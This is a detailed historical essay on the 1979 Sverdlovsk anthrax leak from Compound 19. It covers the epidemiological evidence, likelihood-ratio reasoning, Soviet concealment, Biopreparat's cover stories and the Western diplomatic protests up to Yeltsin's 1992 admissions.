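The autopsies showed how the spores had entered the victims but not where the spores had come from. To find out, the team needed to know where each victim had been in early April 1979. Guillemin and her colleagues interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, as well as nine survivors or their relatives. They returned for more interviews in August 1993.

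Meselson and colleagues knew where 66 patients lived and worked, and mapped them by where they had probably spent their days. They placed most workers at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on vacation at home. Of the 66, 57 fell within a narrow zone about 4 kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other nine lived in the zone but worked elsewhere.

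The best evidence of the date came from five reservists. They lived and worked in other parts of the city, but had attended daytime classes at Compound 32, the army base next to Compound 19, in the first week of April. The classes began at 8:30 on Monday 2 April, which one family confirmed from a diary. The deaths of the reservists and of residents of the two compounds also contradict the Soviet doctors' claim that there were no cases among military personnel.

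Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther south, all on the same line as the human cases. In Abramovo, 50 kilometers from Compound 19, seven sheep and a cow died or had to be slaughtered. If tainted meat caused the outbreak, animals must have fallen ill before people did. Some Soviet documents mentioned livestock losses on 28 March and 3 April, but the earliest loss the team could link to an anthrax diagnosis was on 5 April, a day after the first recorded human illness.

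The team then checked wind reports that the city's airport had issued every three hours. Between the reservists' arrival and the first illness, the wind blew along the line of cases only on 2 April, from 4 a.m. until 7 p.m. Fewer than 2% of the reports for the rest of April showed a wind from that direction.

A Russian official objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused many more cases close to the compound than farther away. The team replied that a cloud widens as it thins. By their calculation, the dose at the center of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 300 meters and 3 kilometers from the source, but the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of four. The reply is reasonable, though the team had little information about where people in the two compounds had been that day. The team could not explain why nobody under 24 had died, except to suggest that older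 people might be more susceptible.

Meselson called the study "definitive proof", The Moscow Times reported. He now accepted an explanation of the outbreak's source that he had doubted when the CIA consulted him fourteen years earlier.

### A rough likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of ten means the evidence should multiply the odds in favor of the first explanation by ten. The figures from the 1994 study allow a rough calculation, with assumptions chosen to favor the meat explanation.

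The two compounds, the houses south of them and the ceramics factory held about 24,000 people in a city of 1.2 million. Sellers might have taken the infected meat mainly to the south of the city, so that half of the people it infected would have spent their days in this zone anyway. Even then, if the 66 patients were independent of one another, the chance of finding 57 or more of them there would be less than one in a billion.

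The infections were not necessarily independent, because one carcass can infect many people in one place. If they all came from just five separate sales, each with an even chance of reaching people in the zone, the chance that all five did so would be one in 32. A cloud from Compound 19 would have made this pattern nearly certain, so it is about 30 times as likely under that explanation as under five sales of tainted meat.

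This calculation assumes that the villages with sick livestock could have lain in any direction across the southern half of the compass, a range of 180 degrees. Meselson and colleagues estimated the direction of the line of cases to within 10 degrees either way, a range of 20 degrees. The chance that the villages would fall within that range by accident is one in nine. The six villages count as a single observation because they may have shared a road or a feed supplier.

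If tainted meat had caused the outbreak, the wind would have matched the line of cases only by coincidence. It blew along that line in at most 2% of reports for the rest of April. However, the team searched three days, 2 to 4 April, for a matching time, which raises the chance of a coincidence to about 6%. The match is therefore about 17 times as likely under an airborne release as under tainted meat.

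| Evidence | Chance if spores blew from Compound 19 | Chance if meat was the cause | Ratio | Available to outsiders in 1980? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 57 of 66 patients in one narrow zone | Nearly 1 | About 1 in 30 | 30 | Only the cluster at the ceramics factory |
| Sick livestock on the same line | Nearly 1 | 1 in 9 | 9 | Partly, from Soviet journals that autumn |
| Wind along the line on 2 April | Nearly 1 | About 1 in 17 | 17 | Yes, from archived airport reports |

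The product of the three ratios is about 4,500. Someone who initially thought meat was ten times as likely as a cloud should therefore have concluded that a cloud was about 450 times as likely as meat.

The multiplication tilts the result toward a cloud by treating the three pieces of evidence as independent. A main road running south from the city might have put both the meat buyers and the affected farms on one line. Without the villages, the total falls to about 500. If the patients' locations were also used only to fix the direction of the line, the wind would be the only evidence left, and the same skeptic would end up slightly in favor of a cloud.

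The wind is the one piece of evidence that a meat seller could not have influenced. But its ratio is based on one month of reports, and the wind can blow from the same direction for days at a time. If northerly winds were three times as common in early April as in the rest of the month, the ratio would be about six instead of 17. The calculation also leaves out the autopsies, which would raise the total considerably, though no one can say exactly how much because so few doctors have described the organs of people who died of intestinal anthrax.

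### What analysts could have checked in 1980

The airport reports existed from the day of the accident. Meselson and colleagues got them from an archive at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, Colorado. In January 1980 the émigré magazine *Possev* claimed that the wind had blown from the north and that the first patients had entered hospitals on 4 April, and an analyst could have checked both claims against the airport reports. By March the Defense Intelligence Agency also knew about the deaths at the ceramics factory. An analyst could then have drawn a line from Compound 19 to the factory and looked for a day in early April when the wind blew along it.

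None of the intelligence reports that Wampler and Blanton summarize mentions such a check. Meselson had at least thought about the wind, since his April 1980 memorandum included calculations of the dose that people downwind would have received. He also told Statecraft that when Soviet journals named some of the affected villages, he noticed that four lay in a straight line and thought a highway might explain it.

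Checking the wind would not have settled the matter, because *Possev*'s source could have remembered a cold north wind correctly and still been wrong about the laboratory. An analyst who trusted the textbooks would also have objected that one windy day could not explain six weeks of illness, but the 1950s studies that answered this objection were already in print. Searching old journals and archived weather reports would have cost very little compared with a satellite.

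Washington could not have obtained the rest of the evidence in 1980. The autopsy samples were hidden in Sverdlovsk, and nobody abroad knew about the reservists or where most of the victims had worked. Learning this would have required Soviet cooperation or interviews in a city closed to foreigners.

### Milligrams or kilograms

Meselson and colleagues also estimated how much anthrax had escaped. In the ceramics factory's large pipe-making building, 10 of about 450 employees fell ill. The team estimated the dose that would kill about 2% of people, then calculated how many spores Compound 19 must have released to deliver that dose at the factory.

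Estimates of the size of the release depend on how dangerous very small doses are, which nobody has tested on people. If some people are far more susceptible than others, about nine spores would kill 2% of those exposed, and the release weighed only a few milligrams. If everyone is equally susceptible, the dose must have been much larger, and the release was 150 times greater, or nearly a gram.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's figure of up to 10 kilograms was more than ten thousand times the upper estimate. Meselson's team considered it hundreds of times too high even after allowing for an inflated death toll.

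William Patrick, who had spent more than 30 years in the American biological weapons program, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" when Meselson presented his estimate. They were relying on earlier American studies of how biological agents spread. Their experience deserves some weight, but weapons are meant to infect most of the people in their path, so that experience may be a poor guide to an accident that infected one person in fifty.

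Later work is closer to Meselson's side. *Quantitative Models of the Dose-Response and Time Course of Inhalational Anthrax* (Toth, Gundlapalli and colleagues, 2013) combined data from monkey experiments and human cases. It estimated that 160 spores would infect 1% of people, which implies about 300 for 2%. Using the 2% dose in the 1994 calculation gives a release of a fraction of a gram. The dose is still an extrapolation, because the monkeys had generally received much higher doses. The calculation also covers only spores fine enough to drift as far as the factory.

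The amount released mattered because the treaty allowed defensive work with biological agents. A release of less than a gram could have come from such work, a possibility that the 1994 study left open.

But a small release is weak evidence of a small stock. A faulty filter lets out only some of what is in the air, so a fraction of a gram could escape from a modest laboratory or a large factory. Ken Alibek, the former deputy director of Biopreparat, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. He and Meselson could both have been right. Both sides in the dispute over grams and kilograms treated the size of the leak as a guide to the size of the program, but only a very large leak could have served as one.

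In *Englund article* (Meselson, 1998), an email to an army colonel, Meselson wrote that he suspected the cloud had come from equipment that made airborne spores for experiments, rather than from a spill or an explosion, but he called the evidence for this slim. Even if he was right, the purpose of the work would remain unclear, since scientists expose animals to airborne spores to test vaccines as well as weapons.

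### The strain and the incubation period

Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (2016), extracted DNA from preserved tissue samples of two victims. Only 1.2% of the genetic material they sequenced came from the anthrax bacterium, and most of the rest was human, but this covered almost the whole bacterial genome. They compared this genome with those of 193 other strains.

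The Sverdlovsk strain's closest relatives were two strains that laboratories use as vaccines, one of them Russian. The researchers found no sign of genetic engineering and no mutations known to make anthrax resistant to antibiotics, and concluded that it was an ordinary natural strain. That is consistent with both a weapons program, which can use a dangerous natural strain unmodified, and vaccine research, which needs a dangerous strain to test whether a vaccine works. The resemblance to laboratory strains is only weak evidence of a laboratory source, because other close relatives came from animals that had died of anthrax in the wild.

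The study did not settle whether several strains had escaped together. In the 1990s Paul Jackson of Los Alamos National Laboratory and his colleagues examined tissue from 11 victims and found four strains, which fits poorly with the Soviet claim that a single batch of bone meal caused the outbreak. Sahl and colleagues found no mixture of strains in their two specimens, but Jackson's group had found none in those two either, so the new result neither confirms nor undermines the earlier one.

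Modeling has also dealt with the objection that misled both Meselson and Medvedev. Toth and colleagues estimated that half of the people infected by small doses would take more than about 12 days to fall ill. This agrees well with the Sverdlovsk cases, in which the longest interval between the release and a fatal illness was 43 days. They also describe an analysis by Wilkening, who found that both the timing of the cases and their distance from Compound 19 fitted a gradual decline in risk as the dose fell, and found no support for a threshold below which nobody falls ill.

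### Recognizing a laboratory outbreak

Dhawan and colleagues have tried to draw general warning signs from cases like Sverdlovsk. In January 2026 they listed 70 reported laboratory accidents that led to outbreaks and studied seven in depth, including Sverdlovsk. They looked for recurring features, such as unusual strains, symptoms, victims or geography, and a slow or misleading official response. Each of the seven outbreaks had between 13 and 19 of the listed features.

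The researchers claim only that their list helps decide which outbreaks deserve a closer look, and it is useful for that. But they drew it up from outbreaks they already attributed to laboratories and did not check how common the features are in natural ones. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires knowing how common they are in both kinds of outbreak. Officials also respond slowly and misleadingly to natural epidemics, as the Soviet Union routinely did.

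They compare the few spores that may have infected the Sverdlovsk victims with the 8,000 to 10,000 usually cited for natural inhalational anthrax, and suggest that the strain might have been weaponized. This comparison is misleading because the larger number is the dose expected to kill about half of those who inhale it, while only 1% to 2% of the workers at the ceramics factory fell ill. A much smaller dose would be expected to infect so small a share of people, whether the spores came from a weapon or an infected animal.

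## A defector's evidence and the private protests of 1989 to 1991

Scientists eventually worked out where the Sverdlovsk anthrax had come from, but Western governments needed a witness from inside the program to learn what the Soviet Union wanted such germs for. In late October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute that belonged to Biopreparat, defected to Britain and began to describe a weapons effort that had been growing since the early 1970s.

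Earlier that month American scientists had visited Leningrad, where Pasechnik worked, without knowing what his institute did. Joshua Lederberg, the Nobel laureate who had judged the tainted-meat explanation very likely true, led the delegation, which had come to the Soviet Union for talks on biological weapons control. According to a record by the National Academy of Sciences (1989), the two sides met in Moscow on 6 October, and the next day the Americans visited an institute of military medicine in Leningrad. Pasechnik's institute was called the Institute of Highly Pure Biopreparations, a name unlikely to make a visitor suspicious.

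### What Pasechnik knew

Dr. Christopher Davis, a British intelligence officer who had questioned Pasechnik, told the American television series *Frontline* that before Pasechnik arrived, analysts had "quite a lot of the bones" of the Soviet program but little detail and almost nothing on weapons.

The outbreak could not have filled that gap because it had exposed only one laboratory and one germ, which the laboratory could lawfully have kept for protective work. Pasechnik had run an institute inside the program, so he knew what its scientists were trying to make. He described a secret nationwide network in which researchers were altering plague and other germs to make them deadlier or resistant to antibiotics. He also partly answered the State Department's 1980 doubt about whether weapons work at Sverdlovsk was continuing, by revealing that the program as a whole had never stopped.

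Davis was most alarmed that part of the program was strategic, meaning that the weapons could decide a whole war. He had in mind plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person and could devastate an enemy's cities. But Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), which was based on a long history he had written with Raymond Zilinskas, reported no evidence of a germ warhead for an intercontinental missile. The weapons were for aircraft that could not reach the United States beyond Alaska, so the likely targets were Europe and China. The Soviets had also not yet added engineered germs to their stocks, which still consisted of ordinary strains. Davis was right about the Soviets' ambition, but he may have overestimated their progress.

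Pasechnik was only one witness, and a defector has reasons to make his knowledge sound important. Still, he was describing his own work, while the emigrants of 1979 and 1980 had mostly repeated what others told them. British and American officials questioned him for several months, and he described places that Western experts could later ask to see. He was probably a better witness to the program than to the accident, because the army ran Compound 19 and its other laboratories separately from Biopreparat.

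### How Biopreparat hid its work

Biopreparat grew out of two government decrees. A top-secret decree in 1971 gave priority to the military uses of biotechnology and ordered the creation of the organization. An open decree in 1974 was meant to speed up the use of biology in medicine, farming and industry. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a study for the US National Defense University, the open decree set up a real civilian program and also gave the new institutes a believable reason to exist.

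Alibek, in *Biohazard*, describes Biopreparat as the state pharmaceutical agency and the hub of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. Davis put the figure at about 50 and said that tens of thousands of people had worked there over the years. Wright's (2001) Guardian obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, mentions only several thousand scientists and technicians, but the network also needed guards, builders and factory workers. Some of its factories made only laboratory equipment and supplies, so the weapons institutes rarely had to buy from outside. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover, plus five laboratories run by the army.

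Much of the production capacity stood in reserve. Leitenberg counted at least seven or eight plants that the government could order to start making germ weapons if a major war seemed likely. In peacetime an inspector at such a plant might have found nothing illegal.

In slides for the University of Maryland (2013), Leitenberg described two layers of cover story at Soviet biological weapons institutes, which the Soviets called legends. Outsiders heard that an institute did civilian work, and about 15% of the work was civilian. Most of the staff heard that the secret part was defense against biological weapons. Only those with a special clearance knew that it was for attack. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance.

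An inspector could therefore have questioned nearly everyone at Vector and heard sincere assurances that the work was defensive. Some of those employees must have guessed the truth. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that only someone very naive could have missed it. But the KGB told scientists in briefings that the United States had its own secret program, and *Pravda* had reported the treaty's entry into force without printing the articles containing the bans.

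American analysts had recognized that such a program would be hard to judge. In a declassified assessment of unclear date, the CIA warned that the Soviets could limit themselves to work that might pass as defensive and still produce enough agent for weapons within months of deciding to.

### Malta and the Katayev papers

President Bush did not mention biological weapons when he met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989, five weeks after the defection. The Berlin Wall had fallen three weeks earlier, and Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, points to other pressing business, including the future of Germany and Gorbachev's shrinking power. Bush's silence was reasonable at that point because the debriefing had barely begun. Davis recalled months of questioning and drafting before the papers reached the top of the British government.

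The Soviets knew that Pasechnik had gone and what he could reveal. Their side of the story survives because Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who dealt with arms control and the defense industry, kept a large private collection of documents. The Hoover Institution's *Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* describes the collection as 20 boxes of memoranda, diaries and reports. Hoffman used it for *The Dead Hand*.

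On 19 December an official drafted a note on the causes of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He wrote that foreigners and Soviet citizens kept asking about it, and that the leadership had decided after a high-level discussion to go on blaming natural causes. He also hinted that the military compound might have been involved.

On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution for the party's Central Committee. The draft proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information with the United States about biological weapons. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected on 10 January. He insisted that there had been no accident at the compound and argued that an exchange would contradict every Soviet statement that the country had never had such weapons.

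The ministry backed down within a day. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording" and had it removed. Two Central Committee officials complained that he should never have circulated the draft and had "no right to disclose" such information. Katayev was one of them. His papers are more credible on this point because he kept a record of his own part in the concealment.

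Yazov's argument shows why the lie was so hard to abandon. Even a vague promise to investigate would have cast doubt on ten years of Soviet denials and on the country's yearly declarations under the BWC's confidence-building measures. The Foreign Ministry could not point to foreign demands for an answer to Pasechnik's evidence, because no Western government had yet raised it. An earlier protest might have strengthened the ministry's case, though Yazov and the KGB would probably still have won.

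### The protest of May 1990

Davis recalled that Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher had authorized a joint démarche by April. The British and American ambassadors, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered it in Moscow on 14 May. They told Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister, that they had information about a large, secret Soviet biological weapons program. Leitenberg's testimony dates the meeting to mid-March and his slides date it to 15 May, but Bessmertnykh's own notes are better evidence. The two governments said they hoped to settle the matter without public discussion.

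The March 1980 challenge had been public, and the requests of the later 1980s had concerned only one outbreak and one set of published declarations.

Gorbachev asked for an explanation, and on 15 May Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent him and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a three-page letter. Zaikov acknowledged the program and wrote that by 1985 the military had developed 12 agents and the means of using them. But he left a good deal out and falsely told Gorbachev that the United States was doing the same thing. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to the world.

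How much Gorbachev already knew is less clear. Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove "with absolute certainty" that he knew of an illegal program, and that he was one of only four men who knew everything, along with Zaikov, Yazov and the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov. Yet Leitenberg also says the military habitually lied to Gorbachev, which contradicts the claim that he knew everything. Hoffman calls his role before the letter unclear.

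The strongest evidence that Gorbachev knew earlier comes from November 1986, when the Politburo discussed the program because it expected foreign inspectors under a future chemical weapons treaty. It set a timetable of about 18 months for destroying the stocks and the lines that filled the weapons, but the military and Biopreparat then won repeated extensions. Gorbachev led the Politburo, so he must at least have learned that there were stocks to destroy. He may well have believed that officials had since carried out more of the order than they had.

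Officials from the arms industry's governing commission and from Biopreparat drafted the formal Soviet reply to the démarche. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy director, took it to Karpov at the Foreign Ministry. According to Leitenberg's slides, Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Alibek words the remark differently in his memoir and is probably the source of both versions, but the remark is consistent with Karpov's attempt in January to get a little more openness.

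### From Zagorsk to Camp David

Secretary of State James Baker arrived in Moscow that same week to prepare for a summit. On 17 May Shevardnadze took him to a monastery at Zagorsk, a town that also housed one of the army's biological institutes. In the car, with only two interpreters present, Baker handed him a short paper on what Washington knew. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true, but that he would check.

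Baker told the story to the same television series in Frontline's *James Baker*. He placed the conversation in late 1990 or early 1991 but called his memory vague. He also recalled that an embarrassed Shevardnadze later admitted to him that there had been some activity and promised that it would stop. The Katayev papers contain no such admission. Baker trusted Shevardnadze and believed that the military had withheld information from him. But the Foreign Ministry had circulated its draft on openness four months before the drive, and Zaikov had addressed his letter to Shevardnadze as well as to Gorbachev.

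The two governments gave biological weapons only a little of their attention. The instructions the Politburo (1990) approved for the talks with Baker made a treaty halving strategic nuclear weapons the main task and declared a united Germany in NATO unacceptable. Six men, including Zaikov, Yazov and Kryuchkov, signed the covering note on the day of Zaikov's letter. Baker spent five hours with Gorbachev on 18 May, and they discussed Germany, Lithuania, the Soviet economy and nuclear arms, according to the National Security Archive's *The Washington/Camp David Summit 30 Years Ago* (2020).

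Bush raised biological weapons with Gorbachev in private at Camp David on 2 June. Gorbachev had received Zaikov's letter more than two weeks earlier. According to Leitenberg's slides, Gorbachev first told Western leaders during these months that he did not know but would find out. Later he said that the Soviet Union had no such weapons, and added that he had heard the Americans did.

Leitenberg is also scathing about Bush, who in his account sounded unsure of the charge and did not want to deliver the CIA's ten-page summary himself. Leitenberg warns that this description rests on Soviet documents and Gorbachev's book. It may be unfair to Bush, because Soviet officials and Gorbachev had reason to make the accusation look weak.

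Washington had leverage because Gorbachev badly wanted a trade agreement to show for the summit. Baker had warned the Soviets that pressure on the Baltic republics would hold it up, but there is no sign that anyone gave a similar warning about biological weapons. Bush signed the trade agreement before he and Gorbachev went to Camp David.

### Shevardnadze's reply

In July Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper, this time in Paris. Officials met in Zaikov's office on 27 and 30 July to draft an answer for the ministers' next meeting, at Irkutsk in Siberia. Their draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), had Shevardnadze say "We have no biological weapons" and claim that no current activity in the Soviet Union broke the convention. He kept both statements in the version he used on 1 August.

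Shevardnadze also offered to let American experts visit any biological facility named in Baker's paper and to let American scientists work there, even before the end of the year. Moscow was considering a law that would make breaches of the BWC a crime, and it wanted an agreement on openness before the treaty's review conference in September 1991. In the final text, Shevardnadze also proposed joint research on defenses against biological weapons.

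Soviet officials could invite inspectors in while hiding a weapons program because they had been expecting inspectors since 1986 and the institutes had cover stories ready. They could also hope that a polite tour would end the matter. The offer covered only places the Americans could name, and the two sides negotiated for nearly half a year before anyone went.

Shevardnadze apparently felt some shame about the reply. In his memoirs he wrote that Baker might have had doubts about his honesty over "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here", and that lying is never worthwhile. The public learned nothing of the exchange. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Baker, Shevardnadze OK Cooperation in Asia; No Afghan Breakthrough* (1990), the two ministers announced that their countries no longer saw each other as adversaries in Asia and admitted they had not settled the war in Afghanistan.

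### The Russian press investigates

Three weeks later, on 22 August, Natalya Zenova challenged the tainted-meat explanation in the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta*. She concluded that the 1979 epidemic had come from an accident at a secret military laboratory, which she called Garrison 19. Drawing on reports from the city that spring, she wrote that the military was still trying to hide what had happened, and she called for a parliamentary inquiry. In October Sergey Parfenov published a second investigation in the magazine *Rodina*.

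American intelligence read Zenova's article closely. In a report of 4 September, which Wampler and Blanton summarize, the CIA suggested that Boris Yeltsin's long connection with Sverdlovsk might force a new official explanation. Yeltsin, who now led the Russian republic, had been the region's party chief in 1979. The CIA also thought that the Soviets had recently cleaned the laboratory and that this might prevent a thorough inquiry.

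Zenova had reached the right conclusion about the source without Pasechnik's evidence, which was still secret. It would have given her and the legislators she appealed to a far stronger case. But publishing it might also have let the military dismiss her as a mouthpiece for British intelligence, so disclosure might not have helped her.

### Four institutes in January 1991

A small British and American team, including Davis, spent two weeks in the Soviet Union in January 1991. It visited four Biopreparat institutes: one in Leningrad, two south of Moscow (an immunology institute and a large center for research on bacteria at Obolensk), and Vector, at Koltsovo near Novosibirsk. All four were officially civilian, and the team saw none of the army's own laboratories.

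The hosts kept to a tight schedule and filled much of it with speeches. They banned video and said they would take any photographs themselves. The laboratories were spotless. Davis recalled that if the hosts could not explain a piece of equipment as drug research, they called it defensive, following the order of the cover stories.

At Obolensk the visitors found a heavy steel chamber with its lights out, and the hosts said the bulb or the switch had failed. When a colleague passed Davis a torch, one of the Soviets seized Davis's hand and held it until an interpreter intervened. The inside of the chamber's thick steel door was badly dented. Davis took the dents as evidence that scientists had set off explosions in the chamber to spread germs in the air, but the hosts said workmen had hammered the door because it did not fit.

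At Vector, Davis asked whether the institute had smallpox, which an international agreement allowed the Soviet Union to keep only at one laboratory in Moscow. His hosts said no, though they talked about copying the virus's genes. They then held his group in a room for about an hour while they made telephone calls. Davis believed that Vector was testing and producing smallpox for use as a weapon, and he said that others later confirmed it.

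The visitors came away more suspicious. The dented door is their best physical evidence, because researchers working on defense also spread germs in sealed chambers but have much less reason to do it with explosives. The size of the laboratories is weaker evidence, since the Soviet Union was openly trying to build up its biotechnology. Without Pasechnik, the visitors would have had only the door and some strange answers to go on. He had told them what to look for, and what they found supported his testimony.

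### The return visits

Moscow expected to inspect American sites in return. Leitenberg notes that Britain opposed this because it implied that both sides were under equal suspicion. The Americans agreed, and in late 1991 a mixed group from Biopreparat, the Defense Ministry and probably the KGB toured former American facilities. These included Pine Bluff in Arkansas, where the United States had produced germ weapons until President Nixon ended the program. Much of the old equipment was rusting or gone. According to Davis, the Americans answered every question they could and gave details of the old program that even other Americans had never heard.

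Davis thought the tour convinced some of the visitors. Others went home and argued that the United States could restart Pine Bluff within months, so it was prudent to keep something in reserve. He called this nonsense, and assumed that the same people then persuaded Yeltsin. He was not present at those conversations, but the Soviet military had good reason to want such an argument.

Soviet suspicion had some basis. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research, and after Nixon's announcement in 1969 a double agent kept reporting that a secret germ program was still running. The National Security Council and the CIA found out early in 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year. A remark Pasechnik made after defecting led the CIA to look into the matter again.

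Leitenberg called the operation incomprehensibly foolish but concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that it had not influenced the decision to cheat. He found no mention of it in the Politburo papers he saw, which begin only in 1986. He also doubted that Soviet intelligence had located a site that could have housed a hidden American program. Even so, the operation gave Soviet officers who believed in such a program a reason to distrust an empty factory.

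### For and against private pressure

Western leaders wanted other things from Gorbachev in 1990, and he was losing control. Matlock described him that May as "less a man in control" than an embattled leader. Gorbachev had instructions to refuse a united Germany in NATO, but in Washington he conceded much more than they allowed. A public scandal over germ weapons that month could have strengthened the officials who wanted him to concede nothing, including those protecting the program. The danger became clear in August 1991, when Yazov and Kryuchkov joined the attempted coup against him.

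Quiet diplomacy also got Western experts inside Biopreparat, which ten years of public accusation had not done. British and American leaders let Moscow know that they would not publicly condemn it if it told the truth in private. Davis, who thought the program extremely dangerous, took part in this policy.

The private protests of 1990 were a fair test of whether the Soviets would be franker without publicity, because Western governments had much better evidence than in 1980 and a friendlier Soviet leader to deal with. Shevardnadze still denied everything. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which British and American leaders, ministers or ambassadors pressed the Soviets to close the program, "with no success". The Soviets continued advanced research throughout.

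The Soviets destroyed weapons stocks between 1989 and 1991. Leitenberg dates the start to late 1989, three years after the Politburo first discussed destroying them and months before the démarche. The protests therefore cannot have started the destruction, though fear of exposure after Pasechnik defected may have sped it up.

Secrecy also had drawbacks. Bush continued to accuse the Soviet Union in general terms in his reports to Congress, but other members of the BWC went into the review conference of September 1991 without the evidence from Pasechnik or the visits. The policy also outlasted its original reasons. Germany united in October 1990, and Bush and Gorbachev signed the strategic arms treaty in July 1991, yet in January 1993 a British minister still told Parliament that the exchanges with Moscow had been confidential and that the government had no plans to publish them (Hansard, *HC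 Deb 27 January 1993*). That month The Spectator (1993) became the first British publication to print Pasechnik's name.

The lack of any penalty probably mattered more than the lack of publicity. Washington had held up the strategic arms treaty over the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the Politburo's instructions of May 1990 confirmed that the Soviets would dismantle it completely. The Americans set no such condition about germ weapons. One argument for the difference was that the treaty would remove thousands of nuclear warheads, and the end of a germ program was much harder to verify than the dismantling of a radar. That argument was strong in June 1990, when Germany's future was still open, but much weaker after January 1991, when Western experts had seen for themselves that the Soviets were deceiving them.

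## Yeltsin's admission and the return to denial

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, President Boris Yeltsin inherited the part of its germ weapons program on Russian soil. He had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region when the spores escaped. Within five months he had admitted that military work caused the outbreak and that the weapons program was real. He made the admissions in several statements, and the evidence behind them differs.

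### What Yeltsin said, and when

Yeltsin first made the admission privately, to President Bush. At their summit in February 1992, according to Wampler and Blanton, he agreed that the Soviet Union had violated the BWC, attributed the Sverdlovsk outbreak to an accident at a biological warfare installation, and promised to clean up the problem. Bush told reporters on 1 February that the new relationship between the two countries rested on trust, according to the transcript in the Public Papers of the Presidents, *The President's News Conference With President Boris Yeltsin of Russia* (1992).

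On 4 April Yeltsin signed the law that promised better pensions to the families of the 1979 victims. Its title gives the disease, the city and the year but no cause, so a government that still blamed meat could have used the same title. By late 2001 the families had apparently never received the extra money.

A week later, on 11 April, Yeltsin issued a decree accepting that the BWC bound Russia as the Soviet Union's successor and declaring biological programs that violated it illegal, according to the summary in the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). Strictly speaking, the decree only banned something that Soviet governments had always denied doing. But Viktor Litovkin concluded in *Izvestia* on 27 April that the work had taken place, under the headline "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived", as translated in CBW Events' *USSR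 and the Biological Weapons Convention*.

Yeltsin was blunter in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*. "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush," he said. He explained that some of his own experts had done everything they could to keep the truth from him, and that he had caught them "red-handed" at two test sites, where they were contaminating land with anthrax and watching the wild animals that went there. (Wampler and Blanton date this remark to 27 May in their text, but their footnote cites the issue of 30 April, and an American government service published a translation on 5 May.)

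On 27 May the same newspaper asked him why he had kept quiet for so long, and he answered that nobody had asked him. He also said that when he learned of the weapons work in Sverdlovsk he had gone to Yuri Andropov, then chairman of the KGB, who telephoned the defense minister and ordered the production facilities scrapped. Yeltsin believed that this had happened, but the laboratories had moved to another region. He said that officials had first blamed the outbreak on a dog and that the KGB had later admitted "our military development was the cause".

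| Date in 1992 | Occasion | On the outbreak | On the weapons program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | Private talk with Bush | A military accident caused it | The Soviet Union had broken the BWC |
| 4 April | Pension law | Anthrax killed people in Sverdlovsk; the title gives no cause | Not the subject |
| 11 April | Decree | Not the subject | Programs that break the BWC are illegal |
| 30 April | Remarks in *Komsomolskaya Pravda* | Not mentioned in the published quotation | Testing had continued, and officials had hidden it from him |
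| 27 May | Interview in *Komsomolskaya Pravda* | The KGB had admitted that military work caused it | The work moved after 1979 and went on until he banned it |

Yeltsin's admission about the weapons program is stronger evidence than his admission about the outbreak. He was speaking as head of state about work that was still going on, he said he had found the test sites himself, and the admission embarrassed his own government. On the outbreak, he was repeating what the KGB had told him. His statement is good evidence that the KGB knew the cause, but it gave outsiders no details to check. The field studies that Matthew Meselson's team began in Sverdlovsk that June contributed far more.

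Yeltsin's account of his own part is less convincing. Andropov left the KGB in 1982, so Yeltsin, by his own account, had known for about ten years that the army was developing germ weapons in his city. He did not speak up in August 1990, when a Soviet weekly blamed the laboratory and he was already leading the Russian republic. He was right that production had moved, but it went to Kazakhstan, a different Soviet republic.

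### Why the admission came then

Yeltsin had less to lose than Mikhail Gorbachev by admitting the program. Gorbachev had led the Politburo while it was running, and he needed the support of the army and the KGB. Yeltsin could blame a party and a state that no longer existed. Dmitri Yazov, the defense minister who had blocked a more open answer in 1990, and the KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov were both under arrest for the coup attempt of August 1991.

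The official story about the outbreak was also losing credibility at home. In November and December 1991, the national newspaper *Izvestia* ran a series on Sverdlovsk that included an article headed "The End of the Urals Anthrax Legend". After that, Yeltsin had little to gain by defending the tainted-meat explanation.

Yeltsin also wanted closer relations with the West, and Russia's collapsing economy needed Western credit. *The First Months of U.S. Relations with the New Russia, 1992* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2023) describes a Russian government that proposed "relations of deep mutual trust and alliance" and an American one that was reluctant to embrace them. Yeltsin could hardly ask for an alliance while his army was running a biological weapons program that Washington already knew about.

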